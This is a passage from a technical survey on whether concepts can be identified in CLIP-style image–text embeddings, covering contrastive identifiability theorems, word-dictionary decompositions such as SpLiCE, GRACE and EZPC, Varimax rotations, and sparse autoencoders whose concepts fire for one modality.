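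The factors **c**, such as the shape of an object, are identical in the image and its caption. The factors **m**₁, such as camera noise, affect only the image, and the factors **m**₂, such as the choice of phrasing, affect only the text. The remaining factors **s** are shared unreliably because the caption depends on a randomly altered copy, $\tilde{\mathbf{s}}$. For example, the caption may name a colour imprecisely. Images and text have separate rendering functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, because drawing a dog and describing one are different processes.

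Daunhawer and colleagues analyse an idealised contrastive loss for an image encoder $g_1$ and a text encoder $g_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(\text{image})-g_2(\text{caption})\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(g_1(\text{image}))+H(g_2(\text{caption}))\big]$$

The distance term is zero only if every image has exactly the same embedding as its caption. The image embedding then can't depend on camera noise, because the text encoder has no information about it. Nor can it depend on colour if the caption's colour sometimes differs from the image's. Maximising the entropy *H* spreads the embeddings evenly over the available range, which stops the encoders from collapsing to a constant or dropping a shared factor. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that each encoder's output is h(**c**) for some invertible function h, so it contains all the information about the shared factors and nothing else, a property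 they call block-identifiability.

Paired data can identify the block of shared factors as a whole, but not the individual factors within it. Suppose the shared factors are an object's size and its height in the picture, with values 3 and 1, and the encoders output their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Both values can be recovered from the output, but each coordinate mixes the two. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect contrastive training to separate shared content from private content, but not "dog" from "grass".

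Its assumptions are demanding. All factors must vary continuously, both rendering functions must be smooth and invertible, and the embedding must have exactly as many dimensions as there are shared factors. The encoders must also reach the exact minimum of a loss computed with infinitely many wrong captions. At that minimum, an image and its caption have identical embeddings, but in CLIP the embeddings of matched pairs are far from identical.

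Daunhawer and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with it. In simulations, a readout of the embeddings explained 95 to 100 per cent of the variance in the shared factors and none in the modality-specific ones. It explained none of the variance in the unreliable factors when these were independent of the shared ones, but up to 89 per cent when the two were related. On rendered scenes with short descriptions, the embeddings contained the object's shape and position and mostly lacked its rotation, the lighting and the background. But a classifier identified which of five phrasings a description used 48 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The researchers attribute this to phrasing being a discrete factor, and real captions contain many discrete choices.

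The proof also has a gap. Its last step infers that h is one-to-one from the fact that h is smooth and spreads the embeddings evenly. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, give a counterexample with two shared factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. One factor sets the distance from the centre of a disc, and the other sets the angle, going round the disc twice as it rises from 0 to 1. A further map stretches the disc back into a square and keeps the points evenly spread. If both encoders compute this function, the embeddings in each matched pair coincide and the loss is at its minimum, yet the factor values (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.6) receive the same embedding.

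Cai and colleagues therefore claim only local recovery. Around almost any set of factor values, small changes in the shared factors produce different embeddings, but two sets of values that are far apart may produce the same embedding. Ruling this out requires further conditions on h.

### Captions that omit or distort factors

Whether a factor is shared depends on the captions as well as the pictures. Cai and colleagues model two kinds of caption error, omitting a factor and misstating it. In their example, the picture shows a large black cat and the caption describes a red cat. The caption omits the size and gets the colour wrong, so only the shape is reliable.

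Encoders at the minimum of the idealised loss provably depend only on factors that the captions neither omit nor distort. The reasoning is the same as for camera noise. If no caption mentions size, the text encoder can't represent it, so an image encoder that responded to size would move the image's representation away from that of the matching text. Adding more pairs with the same omissions and distortions doesn't change this result.

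A probe may be able to predict a factor that captions omit, even if the embedding doesn't depend on it directly. If captions name a dog's breed but never its size, a probe can estimate the size from the breed. In simulations by Cai and colleagues, probes recovered almost nothing about omitted factors that were independent of the others, but partly recovered those correlated with factors in the captions. A successful probe for a concept therefore doesn't show that the model learned that concept from the captions.

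The theorem covers factors missing from every caption, whereas web captions usually mention a concept some of the time. In the 400-million-pair version of LAION, Cai and colleagues found that a colour concept appeared in 2.16 per cent of captions on average, an object in 1.63 per cent and a photo-editing effect in 0.012 per cent. These figures include captions of pictures that don't show the concept, so they don't measure how often captions leave out something visible. CLIP models trained on this collection recognised frequently mentioned groups of concepts, such as animals and objects, better than rarely mentioned ones, such as emotions. However, emotions may be harder to see, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

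Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026) later stated the block result for any number of modalities in *Aligned, yet distinct*. Their proof follows the outline of Daunhawer and colleagues' proof, and the encoders in Cai and colleagues' counterexample also minimise the idealised loss it uses, so the guarantee needs the same weakening. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) identifies a separate block for each subset of modalities, assuming that shared factors may influence modality-specific ones but not the reverse. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) also aims to recover shared factors up to an invertible map. With three or more modalities, overlapping blocks can narrow down which factors belong together, but images and text alone provide only one shared block.

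Vo and colleagues also tried to split each of CLIP's embeddings into a shared part and a private part, using small added networks. They tested these networks on synthetic pictures whose captions named each object's shape, colour and texture. Removing colour from the pictures made it private to the text. With more than eight dimensions, the shared part predicted shape and texture with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, and the private text part always predicted colour correctly. The separation was still incomplete. At 64 dimensions, the private text part predicted texture, which it should not contain, with up to 46 per cent accuracy. Chance was 10 per cent, and every earlier method they tested exceeded 90 per cent.

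### Assumptions that could fix the axes

Identifying individual concepts within a block requires an assumption about the concepts themselves. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats every extraction method as a hypothesis about how concepts are distributed and how they generate the embeddings. If the concepts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, every rotation of them produces the same distribution of embeddings, so the embeddings can't determine the axes. Assumptions of sparsity, non-negativity and equal strength across modalities each rule out some of the alternatives. The contrastive loss doesn't test any of these assumptions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

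Sparsity means that few concepts are active in each input. Suppose some pictures show only a dog, with embeddings such as (0.9, 0), and others only grass, with embeddings such as (0, 0.7). Each embedding has one non-zero weight on the original axes. On the axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the dog embedding has two, 0.54 and −0.72, so sparsity favours the original axes. But if every dog in the collection stood on grass, a single "dog on grass" direction would give a sparser description than separate directions for dog and grass. Sparsity is also more plausible for a caption that names three things than for a photograph of a crowded street.

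A dictionary usually has more directions than dimensions, which creates another ambiguity. Add a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), to "dog" and "grass", and allow two active directions per input. The photograph at (0.8, 0.6) then has three equally sparse descriptions:

| Directions used | Weights |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.80 and 0.60 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.35 and 0.75 |
| (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) | −0.47 and 1.33 |

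*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves in general that two encoders can rebuild the embeddings equally well but activate different concepts, even with a fixed dictionary. It also gives conditions under which two sparse autoencoders must nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of their concepts. Both must rebuild the embeddings accurately, no two concepts can always occur together, and the weights must vary enough. The combined set of directions active in any two typical inputs must also be close to orthogonal, unlike the three directions in the table.

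These conditions guarantee that two sparse autoencoders reach similar solutions, but those solutions may not match the concepts that generated the data. Theorems about recovering the true factors usually require additional assumptions, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of that work assumes a particular data-generating process.

Requiring non-negative weights removes the last row of the table but leaves the other two. Non-negative weights suit a concept such as "dog", which is either absent or present to some degree. They suit brightness less well, since a picture can be darker or lighter than average. Nelson and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders with non-negative weights often learn two opposite directions where one direction with positive and negative weights would be enough.

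Dhimoïla and colleagues add the assumption that a shared concept is equally strong, on average, in images and in text. This assumption alone can't determine the axes, because if images and texts vary equally in every direction, every rotated set of axes satisfies it. It also conflicts with how people write captions. The embedding of the text "a dog" can represent only the dog, while the photograph's embedding, which has the same length, must also represent the lawn and the sky.

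## Describing image embeddings with a dictionary of words

One way to choose the axes is to fix them in advance. CLIP's text encoder maps words into the same space as images, so the embeddings of ordinary words can serve as the dictionary, and each image embedding becomes a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. Every direction therefore starts with a name. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, and later researchers use it as a baseline. SpLiCE requires no training and leaves CLIP unchanged. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary with methods that learn their directions from data.

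### How SpLiCE works

Bhalla and colleagues built the vocabulary from the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M. They removed near-duplicates, so that no two entries had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also removed phrases whose embedding was almost the average of the embeddings of their two words.

Image embeddings lie in a separate region from word embeddings, and sums of word vectors with non-negative weights can't reach it. To deal with this modality gap, the researchers then subtracted the mean image embedding, estimated on COCO, from every image and the mean word embedding from every word, and rescaled all the vectors to length 1. To see what this removes from the images, they described the image mean in words. The words included "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which fit photographs in general.

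Let **z** be a centred image embedding and *C* the matrix whose columns are the centred word vectors. Ideally, one would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum has a cosine of nearly 1 with **z**. Trying every set of words is infeasible, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}\ge 0}\ \lVert C\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{z}\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_k w_k$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total weight, which pushes small weights to exactly zero, so a larger λ leaves fewer words. To turn the words back into an ordinary CLIP embedding, one rescales the weighted sum of word embeddings to length 1, adds the image mean and rescales to length 1 again.

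Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also doesn't place opposites in opposite directions. After centring, the average cosine similarity was 0.14 for 71 pairs of antonyms and 0.61 between words and the same words preceded by "not".

With λ between about 0.2 and 0.3, the method describes most images with 5 to 20 words. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, the main words were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Averaging the weights over many images can also expose biases in a dataset. In the "woman" category of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. The researchers checked the category's 600 pictures and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

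### An example with three words

Suppose the centred space has three coordinates, with "dog" at (1, 0, 0) and "grass" at (0, 1, 0). A photograph has the embedding **z** = (0.64, 0.48, 0.60), where the third coordinate represents something neither word expresses, such as lens blur. Because the two word vectors are at right angles, each weight is the word's dot product with **z**, minus λ, or zero if the result is negative. At λ = 0.2, "dog" gets 0.44 and "grass" gets 0.28. The cosine between their weighted sum and the photograph is 0.80, and no weights can raise it above that because the sum's third coordinate is always zero.

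If a third word, "park", is added at (0.8, 0.6, 0), the best solution gives "park" a weight of 0.60 and the other two words a weight of zero. The quantity that SpLiCE minimises falls from 0.73 to 0.64, while the cosine stays at 0.80. The description changes from "dog, grass" to "park", even though the photograph and the model are the same. Removing near-duplicates from the dictionary wouldn't prevent this, since "park" has a cosine of only 0.8 with "dog" and 0.6 with "grass".

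### What the words preserve

In the 2024 experiments, descriptions of 20 to 35 words kept most of CLIP's accuracy at classifying images without labelled examples. Accuracy was 66 per cent on photographs of scenes, compared with CLIP's 67, and 83 per cent on the object dataset VOC 2007, compared with CLIP's 92. With 512 words, the same as the number of coordinates in the embedding, SpLiCE matched CLIP's accuracy of 55.2 per cent on ImageNet.

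The reconstructed embeddings, however, were often no closer to the originals by cosine similarity than reconstructions from 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic content in CLIP's embeddings, which a dictionary of concepts isn't meant to capture. But the image encoder may also represent meaningful content in directions that no short list of words can reproduce, and a low cosine similarity is consistent with both explanations.

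Later comparisons found larger losses in accuracy. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), SpLiCE scored 38.9 per cent on 100 ImageNet categories, compared with 69.3 for CLIP, and 7.0 per cent on 200 bird species, compared with 47.4. The paper used a different CLIP model and SpLiCE's default settings, so its results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. Fine distinctions between species are hard to express with one- and two-word concepts. Bhalla and colleagues had already found that adding the ImageNet category names, such as "red-breasted merganser", to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly.

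### Moving the word vectors to fit the images

Newer methods recover some of this loss by adjusting the word vectors. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli et al., 2026) introduced GRACE, which first computes the cosine between an image and every word in the vocabulary. A small trained network scales these cosines down by different amounts so that groups of synonyms don't dominate, and a softmax turns them into positive weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ that add up to 1. The reconstruction is $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i = QC\mathbf{w}_i$, where *Q* is a learned rotation applied to all the word vectors, which preserves the angles between them.

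GRACE doesn't require each reconstruction to equal the original embedding. Its main loss is

$$-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_k/\tau}}+\sum_{i,j}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_j-\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_j\big)^2$$

The second sum keeps the similarity between any two images close to its original value. Rotating all the reconstructions together would leave that sum unchanged, so the first sum makes each reconstruction more similar to its own original than to other images. Two further terms favour using few words per image and similar words for images of the same category. The method therefore needs category labels for its training images, but not concept labels.

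Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE on ImageNet with 18,490 concepts from automatically generated captions and compared it with SpLiCE on the same CLIP model. Faithfulness in the table measures how well a reconstruction preserves CLIP's predictions, whether or not they are correct.

| Measure (per cent) | CLIP | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 61.9 | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet faithfulness | – | 51.3 | 60.2 |
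| COCO, right caption ranked first | 51.9 | 32.3 | 41.8 |
| COCO, right image ranked first | 47.5 | 29.9 | 33.6 |

GRACE loses less accuracy than SpLiCE, but the loss is still large, and it is larger for specialised pictures. On 102 kinds of flower, GRACE scored 32.1 per cent, compared with CLIP's 63.4 per cent.

For videos, the researchers trained GRACE on 3.8 million short clips of everyday activities. Its weights had a rank correlation of 0.56 with human ratings of how similar two videos are, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE's weights. In a separate test with a smaller vocabulary, letting the word vectors move more freely made the reconstructions more faithful but reduced the weights' agreement with human ratings. Fixed word vectors gave 67 per cent faithfulness on a video-retrieval task and a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings. A rotation gave 78 per cent and 0.51, and an unrestricted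 linear map gave 80 per cent and 0.48.

Ozdemir and colleagues let each vector move separately in their method, EZPC, published in March 2026. Their aim is to explain why an image matches a category name, so they apply one projection to both. If **v** is the image embedding, **t** the embedding of the category name and $\mathbf{a}_j$ the direction for concept *j*, the score is

$$\sum_j(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_j)(\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{a}_j)=\mathbf{v}^{\top}AA^{\top}\mathbf{t}$$

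Each term is one concept's contribution, and it is large when the embeddings of both the image and the name align strongly with that concept's direction. The directions start as the embeddings of phrases such as "has feathers". For ImageNet, there are 4,751 phrases, which the language model GPT-3 had generated from the category names. Training then balances a loss that keeps the directions close to the original phrase embeddings with one that keeps the scores close to CLIP's.

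The second loss, like CLIP's own loss, can't determine the concepts, because rotating the concept coordinates leaves every score unchanged. Only the first loss connects a direction with its phrase. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave more weight to matching CLIP, accuracy rose, but unrelated phrases appeared among the top concepts.

Before training, the phrase vectors were almost useless for this purpose. Accuracy was 1.3 per cent on the 80 ImageNet categories intended for training and zero on the 20 held-out ones, which is what a classifier would score by giving every image the same one of the 80 names. A likely cause is the large component that all the phrase vectors share. Their average cosine with one another was 0.69, and EZPC doesn't centre them as SpLiCE does. After training, the harmonic mean of accuracy on training and held-out categories was 68.2 per cent for EZPC and 69.3 per cent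 for CLIP on the 100 categories. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it was 48.1 per cent for EZPC and 53.0 per cent for CLIP.

It is less certain that the trained directions kept the meanings of their original phrases. The average cosine similarity between a trained direction and its original phrase was 0.65, which Ozdemir and colleagues take as evidence that the meaning survived. But the average between two different phrases was 0.69 before training, so 0.65 isn't high for this space. A more informative measure would be how often a trained direction is closer to its own phrase than to the others. Some phrases in the explanations are plausible, such as "a red head" for the cardinal, a bird, but the same explanation included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs.

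EZPC's explanations are also long, with an average of 490 active concepts per image. Removing the ten largest contributions changed the predicted category for 16.9 per cent of images, compared with 1.4 per cent when ten random ones were removed. Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that CLIP uses these concepts to make decisions. However, they subtracted the contributions from EZPC's own score, which is defined as the sum of all the contributions, and didn't change anything inside CLIP. The test shows that a few concepts matter a good deal to EZPC's score.

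### Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

A more radical option is to find the directions in the images and use text only to name them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, start with a singular value decomposition, which finds orthogonal directions along which a set of image embeddings varies most. They keep the first *k* and write the matrix of embeddings as approximately $UDV^{\top}$, where the columns of *V* are the directions and *UD* contains each image's weights. Then they apply a rotation *R*, chosen by a method called Varimax, which makes each weight either large or close to zero as far as possible. This changes the concepts but not the reconstruction, because

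$$(UDR)(VR)^{\top}=UDRR^{\top}V^{\top}=UDV^{\top}$$

Each concept is named using the text descriptions whose embeddings point most strongly in its direction. On ImageNet, one rotated direction grouped images of butterflies feeding on flowers, while an unrotated one mixed furniture with animals.

Zhao and colleagues also test whether the embeddings have preferred directions. Structureless noise looks statistically the same under every rotation. They therefore rotate each image's row of *U* independently, which destroys any preferred direction but keeps the row's length, and repeat this many times to find the range expected by chance. One test statistic measures how far the columns of *U* depart from a normal distribution, and the other measures how sparse Varimax can make them. Both fell far outside the chance range for ImageNet photographs, but within it for 10,000 images of random pixels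 (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81).

The result shows that CLIP's image embeddings have some structure, but it doesn't validate any single concept. To support the individual concepts, the researchers rely on a theorem that Varimax recovers the true axes, up to order and sign, if the concepts occur independently and their weights have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Independence is doubtful because some concepts, such as dogs and grass, often appear together. The directions must also be orthogonal, so there can't be more of them than the space has dimensions.

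In another theorem, Zhao and colleagues show that reconstructing embeddings from a fixed vocabulary gives an error of at least $\sigma_k\delta$. Here δ is the smallest error with which combinations of word vectors can reproduce the true concept directions, and $\sigma_k$ is the smallest singular value of the true concepts' weights in the data. They use this bound to explain SpLiCE's losses, but the theorem allows weights of any size and sign. With unrestricted weights, 15,000 word vectors can reproduce every direction in a 512-dimensional space exactly, unless all of them miss some direction completely, as "dog", "grass" and "park" did in the example. If they miss none, δ is zero, and SpLiCE's errors come from its restriction to a few non-negative weights.

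The method's clearest practical result is on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background is a misleading clue to whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Zhao and colleagues split the embeddings into 50 concepts and removed those whose best descriptions shared a background but named different birds. CLIP's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts gave 39.0 per cent, so removing concepts produced nearly all of the improvement.

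### The alignment that a word dictionary assumes

A dictionary of words can describe only things that have names, and it describes them correctly only if each word's vector points in the same direction as the image encoder's representation of the thing it names. Bhalla and colleagues list this among their assumptions. Their proof that a sparse description in words exists assumes that an image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding. Centring brings CLIP closer to this condition by removing the average offset between image and text embeddings, but it doesn't make the image and text directions for each concept match. SpLiCE therefore assumes much of the alignment that a decomposition is meant to explain.

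A mismatch between image and word directions can also add false concepts to a description. Suppose the image encoder represents dogs at (0.8, 0.6), while the word "dog" is at (1, 0) and "grass" is at (0, 1). Without a sparsity penalty, the description of a dog on a bare floor is 0.8 "dog" and 0.6 "grass", and a reader can't tell from these weights that the picture contains no grass.

The main reply is that the words preserve much of what makes the embeddings useful. Removing SpLiCE's weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" for photographs of celebrities reduced accuracy at detecting glasses from 88 to 69 per cent, but accuracy at classifying gender only from 97 to 96. This is good evidence that a word's weight often tracks the thing it names. Gaps in the vocabulary also seem to matter less than one might expect for common objects. When Ozdemir and colleagues cut EZPC's vocabulary from 4,751 phrases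 to 1,000, its score on the 100 ImageNet categories fell only from 68.2 to 67.2 per cent.

But most of these tests compare images with text. The score between an image and a category name depends only on the part of the image embedding that lies along the name's embedding, so a reconstruction can lose anything at right angles to all the names without affecting accuracy. Tests on images alone don't have this limitation. Bhalla and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 images, and it scored 97 per cent with CLIP's embeddings and 95 per cent with SpLiCE's. That supports the reply, but SpLiCE's score was the same with 3 words per image as with 117, so the task may be too easy to reveal what is missing. The poor cosine reconstructions, which also involve images alone, are evidence against the reply.

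### Reading learned prompts

The assumption is less of a problem for text embeddings, because the same encoder produces both the dictionary and the embeddings being described. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, August 2026) applies SpLiCE to text embeddings to study prompt learning, which replaces the words "a photo of a" in front of a category name with vectors that training adjusts to improve accuracy. The learned vectors needn't correspond to any readable words, so the paper uses the same 10,000 words to describe each category's text embedding before and after training.

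They used CoOp, a common prompt-learning method, on 11 image-classification datasets. On average, 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words were still in the top ten after training, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100. For the satellite-image category "annual crop land", "farmland" and "crops" were replaced by words such as "defend" and "baseman". Accuracy tended to rise more on datasets with larger changes, with a correlation of 0.64. With only 11 datasets, this correlation may depend heavily on the satellite images, where accuracy rose by 60.3 percentage points.

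The descriptions were close to the embeddings, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 for the learned prompts, but each needed about 450 words. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't concise and that the ten words displayed may not represent the full description. They also warn that related words can replace one another in the fit, as "park" replaced "dog" and "grass" in the example above, so some of the turnover may come from the method rather than the training. The study doesn't include an intervention test, such as removing "baseman" from the learned embedding and classifying the images again to see whether the word affects the predictions.

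## Learned dictionaries and concepts that respond to one modality

Learning a dictionary from the embeddings requires neither a vocabulary nor the assumption that a word and a picture of the same thing share a direction. Researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each embedding from a few of several thousand directions. The SAE's concepts tend to respond only to images or only to text, and researchers disagree about whether this comes from the embeddings or from the SAE.

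### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an embedding **x**, the encoder computes a score for every concept. A selection step then keeps the highest scores as activations and sets the others to zero:

$$\mathbf{u}=W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b},\qquad \mathbf{a}=\text{select}(\mathbf{u})$$

The decoder multiplies each concept direction by its activation and adds up the results:

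$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j+\mathbf{b}_0$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights *W*, the directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ and the biases **b** and $\mathbf{b}_0$ to minimise the reconstruction loss $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$, averaged over all the embeddings. Row *j* of *W* determines which inputs give concept *j* a high score, and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction the concept adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Row *j* and $\mathbf{d}_j$ can point in different directions. SpLiCE solves an optimisation problem for every image, whereas an SAE needs only one matrix multiplication and the selection step.

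The simplest selection rule, TopK, keeps the *k* highest scores for each input, so a photograph of a blank wall gets as many concepts as one of a crowded street. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the *n* × *k* highest scores across a batch of *n* inputs. Suppose *k* is 2 and the batch contains these two photographs. The street's scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and the wall's are 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. TopK keeps two scores for each photograph, while BatchTopK keeps the four highest of all eight, which gives the street three concepts and the wall one. When Bussmann and colleagues applied BatchTopK to language models, some inputs activated a single concept and others more than 80.

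After training, an input's concepts shouldn't depend on the other inputs in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch selection with one fixed threshold for all concepts and inputs. They set it to the smallest activation that the selection kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

A concept that never passes the selection doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the loss provides no signal for improving it. Researchers often revive these dead concepts by adding an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring ones, usually 512, to reconstruct the error that the active concepts leave.

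### A stable core and an unstable tail

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a vision-language model that learns by predicting each part of its input from the preceding parts. They used 600,000 embeddings of COCO photographs and captions and learned 4,096 concepts. They compared five ways of learning a dictionary, and SAEs reconstructed the embeddings best for a given number of active concepts. BatchTopK did slightly better than the other selection rules.

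To find out which concepts matter for reconstruction, they define the energy of concept *j* as its average activation over the dataset:

$$\text{Energy}_j=\mathbb{E}[a_j]$$

A concept with an activation of 0.5 on 2 per cent of inputs has an energy of 0.01. Stability measures whether two training runs find the same dictionary. The researchers pair each direction in one dictionary with a different direction in the other, choose the pairing π with the highest total similarity, and take the average:

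$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(j)}$$

Two dictionaries of unit-length directions have a stability of 1 if they contain the same directions in any order.

Five SAEs trained on SigLIP 2 with different random starting points had an average stability of only 0.16. However, 512 of the 4,096 concepts held about 99 per cent of the energy, and the stability among each run's 512 most energetic concepts was 0.92. If these concepts match equally well in the full comparison, the other 3,584 have an average similarity of about 0.05, so they differ almost completely between runs.

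Common concepts include "red" and "two women", while rare ones include "yaks" and "Valentine's Day hearts". The rare concepts can be meaningful, but they contribute so little to the reconstruction that different runs produce different ones. The researchers also varied the training data from five images per text to five texts per image. More images led to more image concepts. The high-energy concepts stayed in similar places on a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, though this visual comparison is weaker evidence than the stability scores.

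### Unimodal firing and the direction of a concept

The modality score is the share of a concept's average activation that comes from images:

$$\text{Modality score}_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[a_j]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[a_j]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[a_j]}$$

In all four models, the scores cluster near 0 and 1, with some concepts in between. Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each concept by its energy and found that nearly all the energy belongs to unimodal concepts, those with scores near 0 or 1.

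The modality gap should produce part of this pattern. An SAE with the same decoder bias for both modalities can reproduce the offset between images and text only through its concepts, such as ones that fire for every image or every text. These concepts are unimodal and have high energy, but they needn't describe anything in a particular image.

To test whether the other concepts also encode modality, Papadimitriou and colleagues projected all the embeddings onto each concept direction and measured how accurately the result separated images from text. An accuracy of 100 per cent means that the concept lies along a direction that separates the modalities, and 50 per cent means that it is orthogonal to all such directions. Many concepts scored close to 50 per cent, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so the researchers regard them as largely cross-modal in meaning.

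The conclusion is least certain for the concepts that look most cross-modal. Low-energy concepts were particularly likely to score near 50 per cent, and these are the concepts that change from one training run to the next. High-energy concepts often separated the modalities almost perfectly, although some did not. Near-orthogonality to the modality gap is also weak evidence that a concept represents something images and text share, because a random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given vector.

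### How one threshold can block a modality

A concept can be nearly orthogonal to the modality gap and still fire for only one modality because the selection step selects only the highest scores. Suppose 2 per cent of photographs and 2 per cent of captions are about surfboards. The table gives their scores on a "surfboard" concept whose encoder has no bias and has weights equal to the concept's direction.

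| Input | Score | Activation at a threshold of 0.30 | Activation at a threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a surfboard | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Caption about a surfboard | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Any other photograph | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other caption | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.30, the concept fires only for photographs, so its modality score is 1. But its direction hardly distinguishes images from text. The average image scores 0.02 × (0.34 − 0.27) = 0.0014 higher than the average caption. The best classifier based on this score would label everything above 0.30 an image and everything else a text. It would correctly label 2 per cent of the images and all the texts, which is 51 per cent accuracy on equal numbers of each. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 changes the modality score to 0.34/(0.34 + 0.27), or 0.56, which makes the concept bimodal even though the model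 and the concept's direction are unchanged.

Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the SAE projection effect. They illustrate it with a concept whose image and text scores overlap heavily, but only text scores pass the threshold. The example shows that the effect can occur, but not how many of the unimodal concepts it accounts for.

It also does not explain why one modality scores higher. The text encoder may represent surfboards in a somewhat different direction from the image encoder, or the encoder weights may contain a component along the modality gap that the concept's own direction lacks. With CLIP's gap of 0.82, a component of 0.1 would raise every image's score by 0.08 relative to every text's, which is slightly more than the difference between the surfboard photograph and its caption.

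### Bridges between unimodal concepts

If images and text activate different concepts, something must still make the embeddings of a photograph and its caption similar. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that pairs of unimodal concepts do this. Their bridge score for concept *i* in the image and concept *j* in the caption is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[a_i^{\text{image}}\,a_j^{\text{text}}\big]\;(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

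where the average runs over matching image–caption pairs. The score is high if the two concepts are often active together and point in similar directions. In the SAEs that Papadimitriou and colleagues use, which have no decoder bias, the bridge scores of all pairs of concepts add up to the average similarity between a reconstructed image and its reconstructed caption. Each score is therefore that pair's average contribution to the alignment.

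In CLIP, the text concept "banana" has bridges to several visual concepts, including bananas on a table, bananas being held and cut bananas. A visual concept for surfboards connects to a group of related descriptions. Other bridges link concepts for actions, such as skateboarding, or materials, such as wood. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that unimodal concepts together align the modalities, without the need for a shared concept.

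The examples are plausible, but a high bridge score doesn't show that a pair of concepts helps to match the right caption with the right image. Suppose that "pictured dog" and "written dog" have activations of 0.6 and 0.5, a cosine of 0.8, and occur together in 5 per cent of image–text pairs. Their bridge score is 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012. If one concept instead had an activation of 0.5 for every image and another had 0.5 for every text, with a cosine of 0.2, their bridge score would be 0.05, about four times as high. But they would add the same 0.05 to every image–text pair, matched or mismatched, and a constant like this doesn't affect the contrastive loss. Subtracting the average contribution to mismatched pairs would reduce their score to zero and barely change that of the dog concepts. A more direct test would be to remove the bridged concepts and measure how much worse retrieval gets.

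### Whether the autoencoder creates the split

In the bridge account, the unimodal concepts are part of the model's own structure. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) argue in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* that they result at least partly from the SAE's training. They call a dictionary modality-split if no image and text ever activate the same concept. A photograph and its caption can then have similar embeddings but no active concepts in common. For example, if the photograph activates only "pictured dog" and the caption only "written dog", and these directions have a cosine of 0.8, the embeddings have a similarity of 0.8 but their activations have a similarity of zero.

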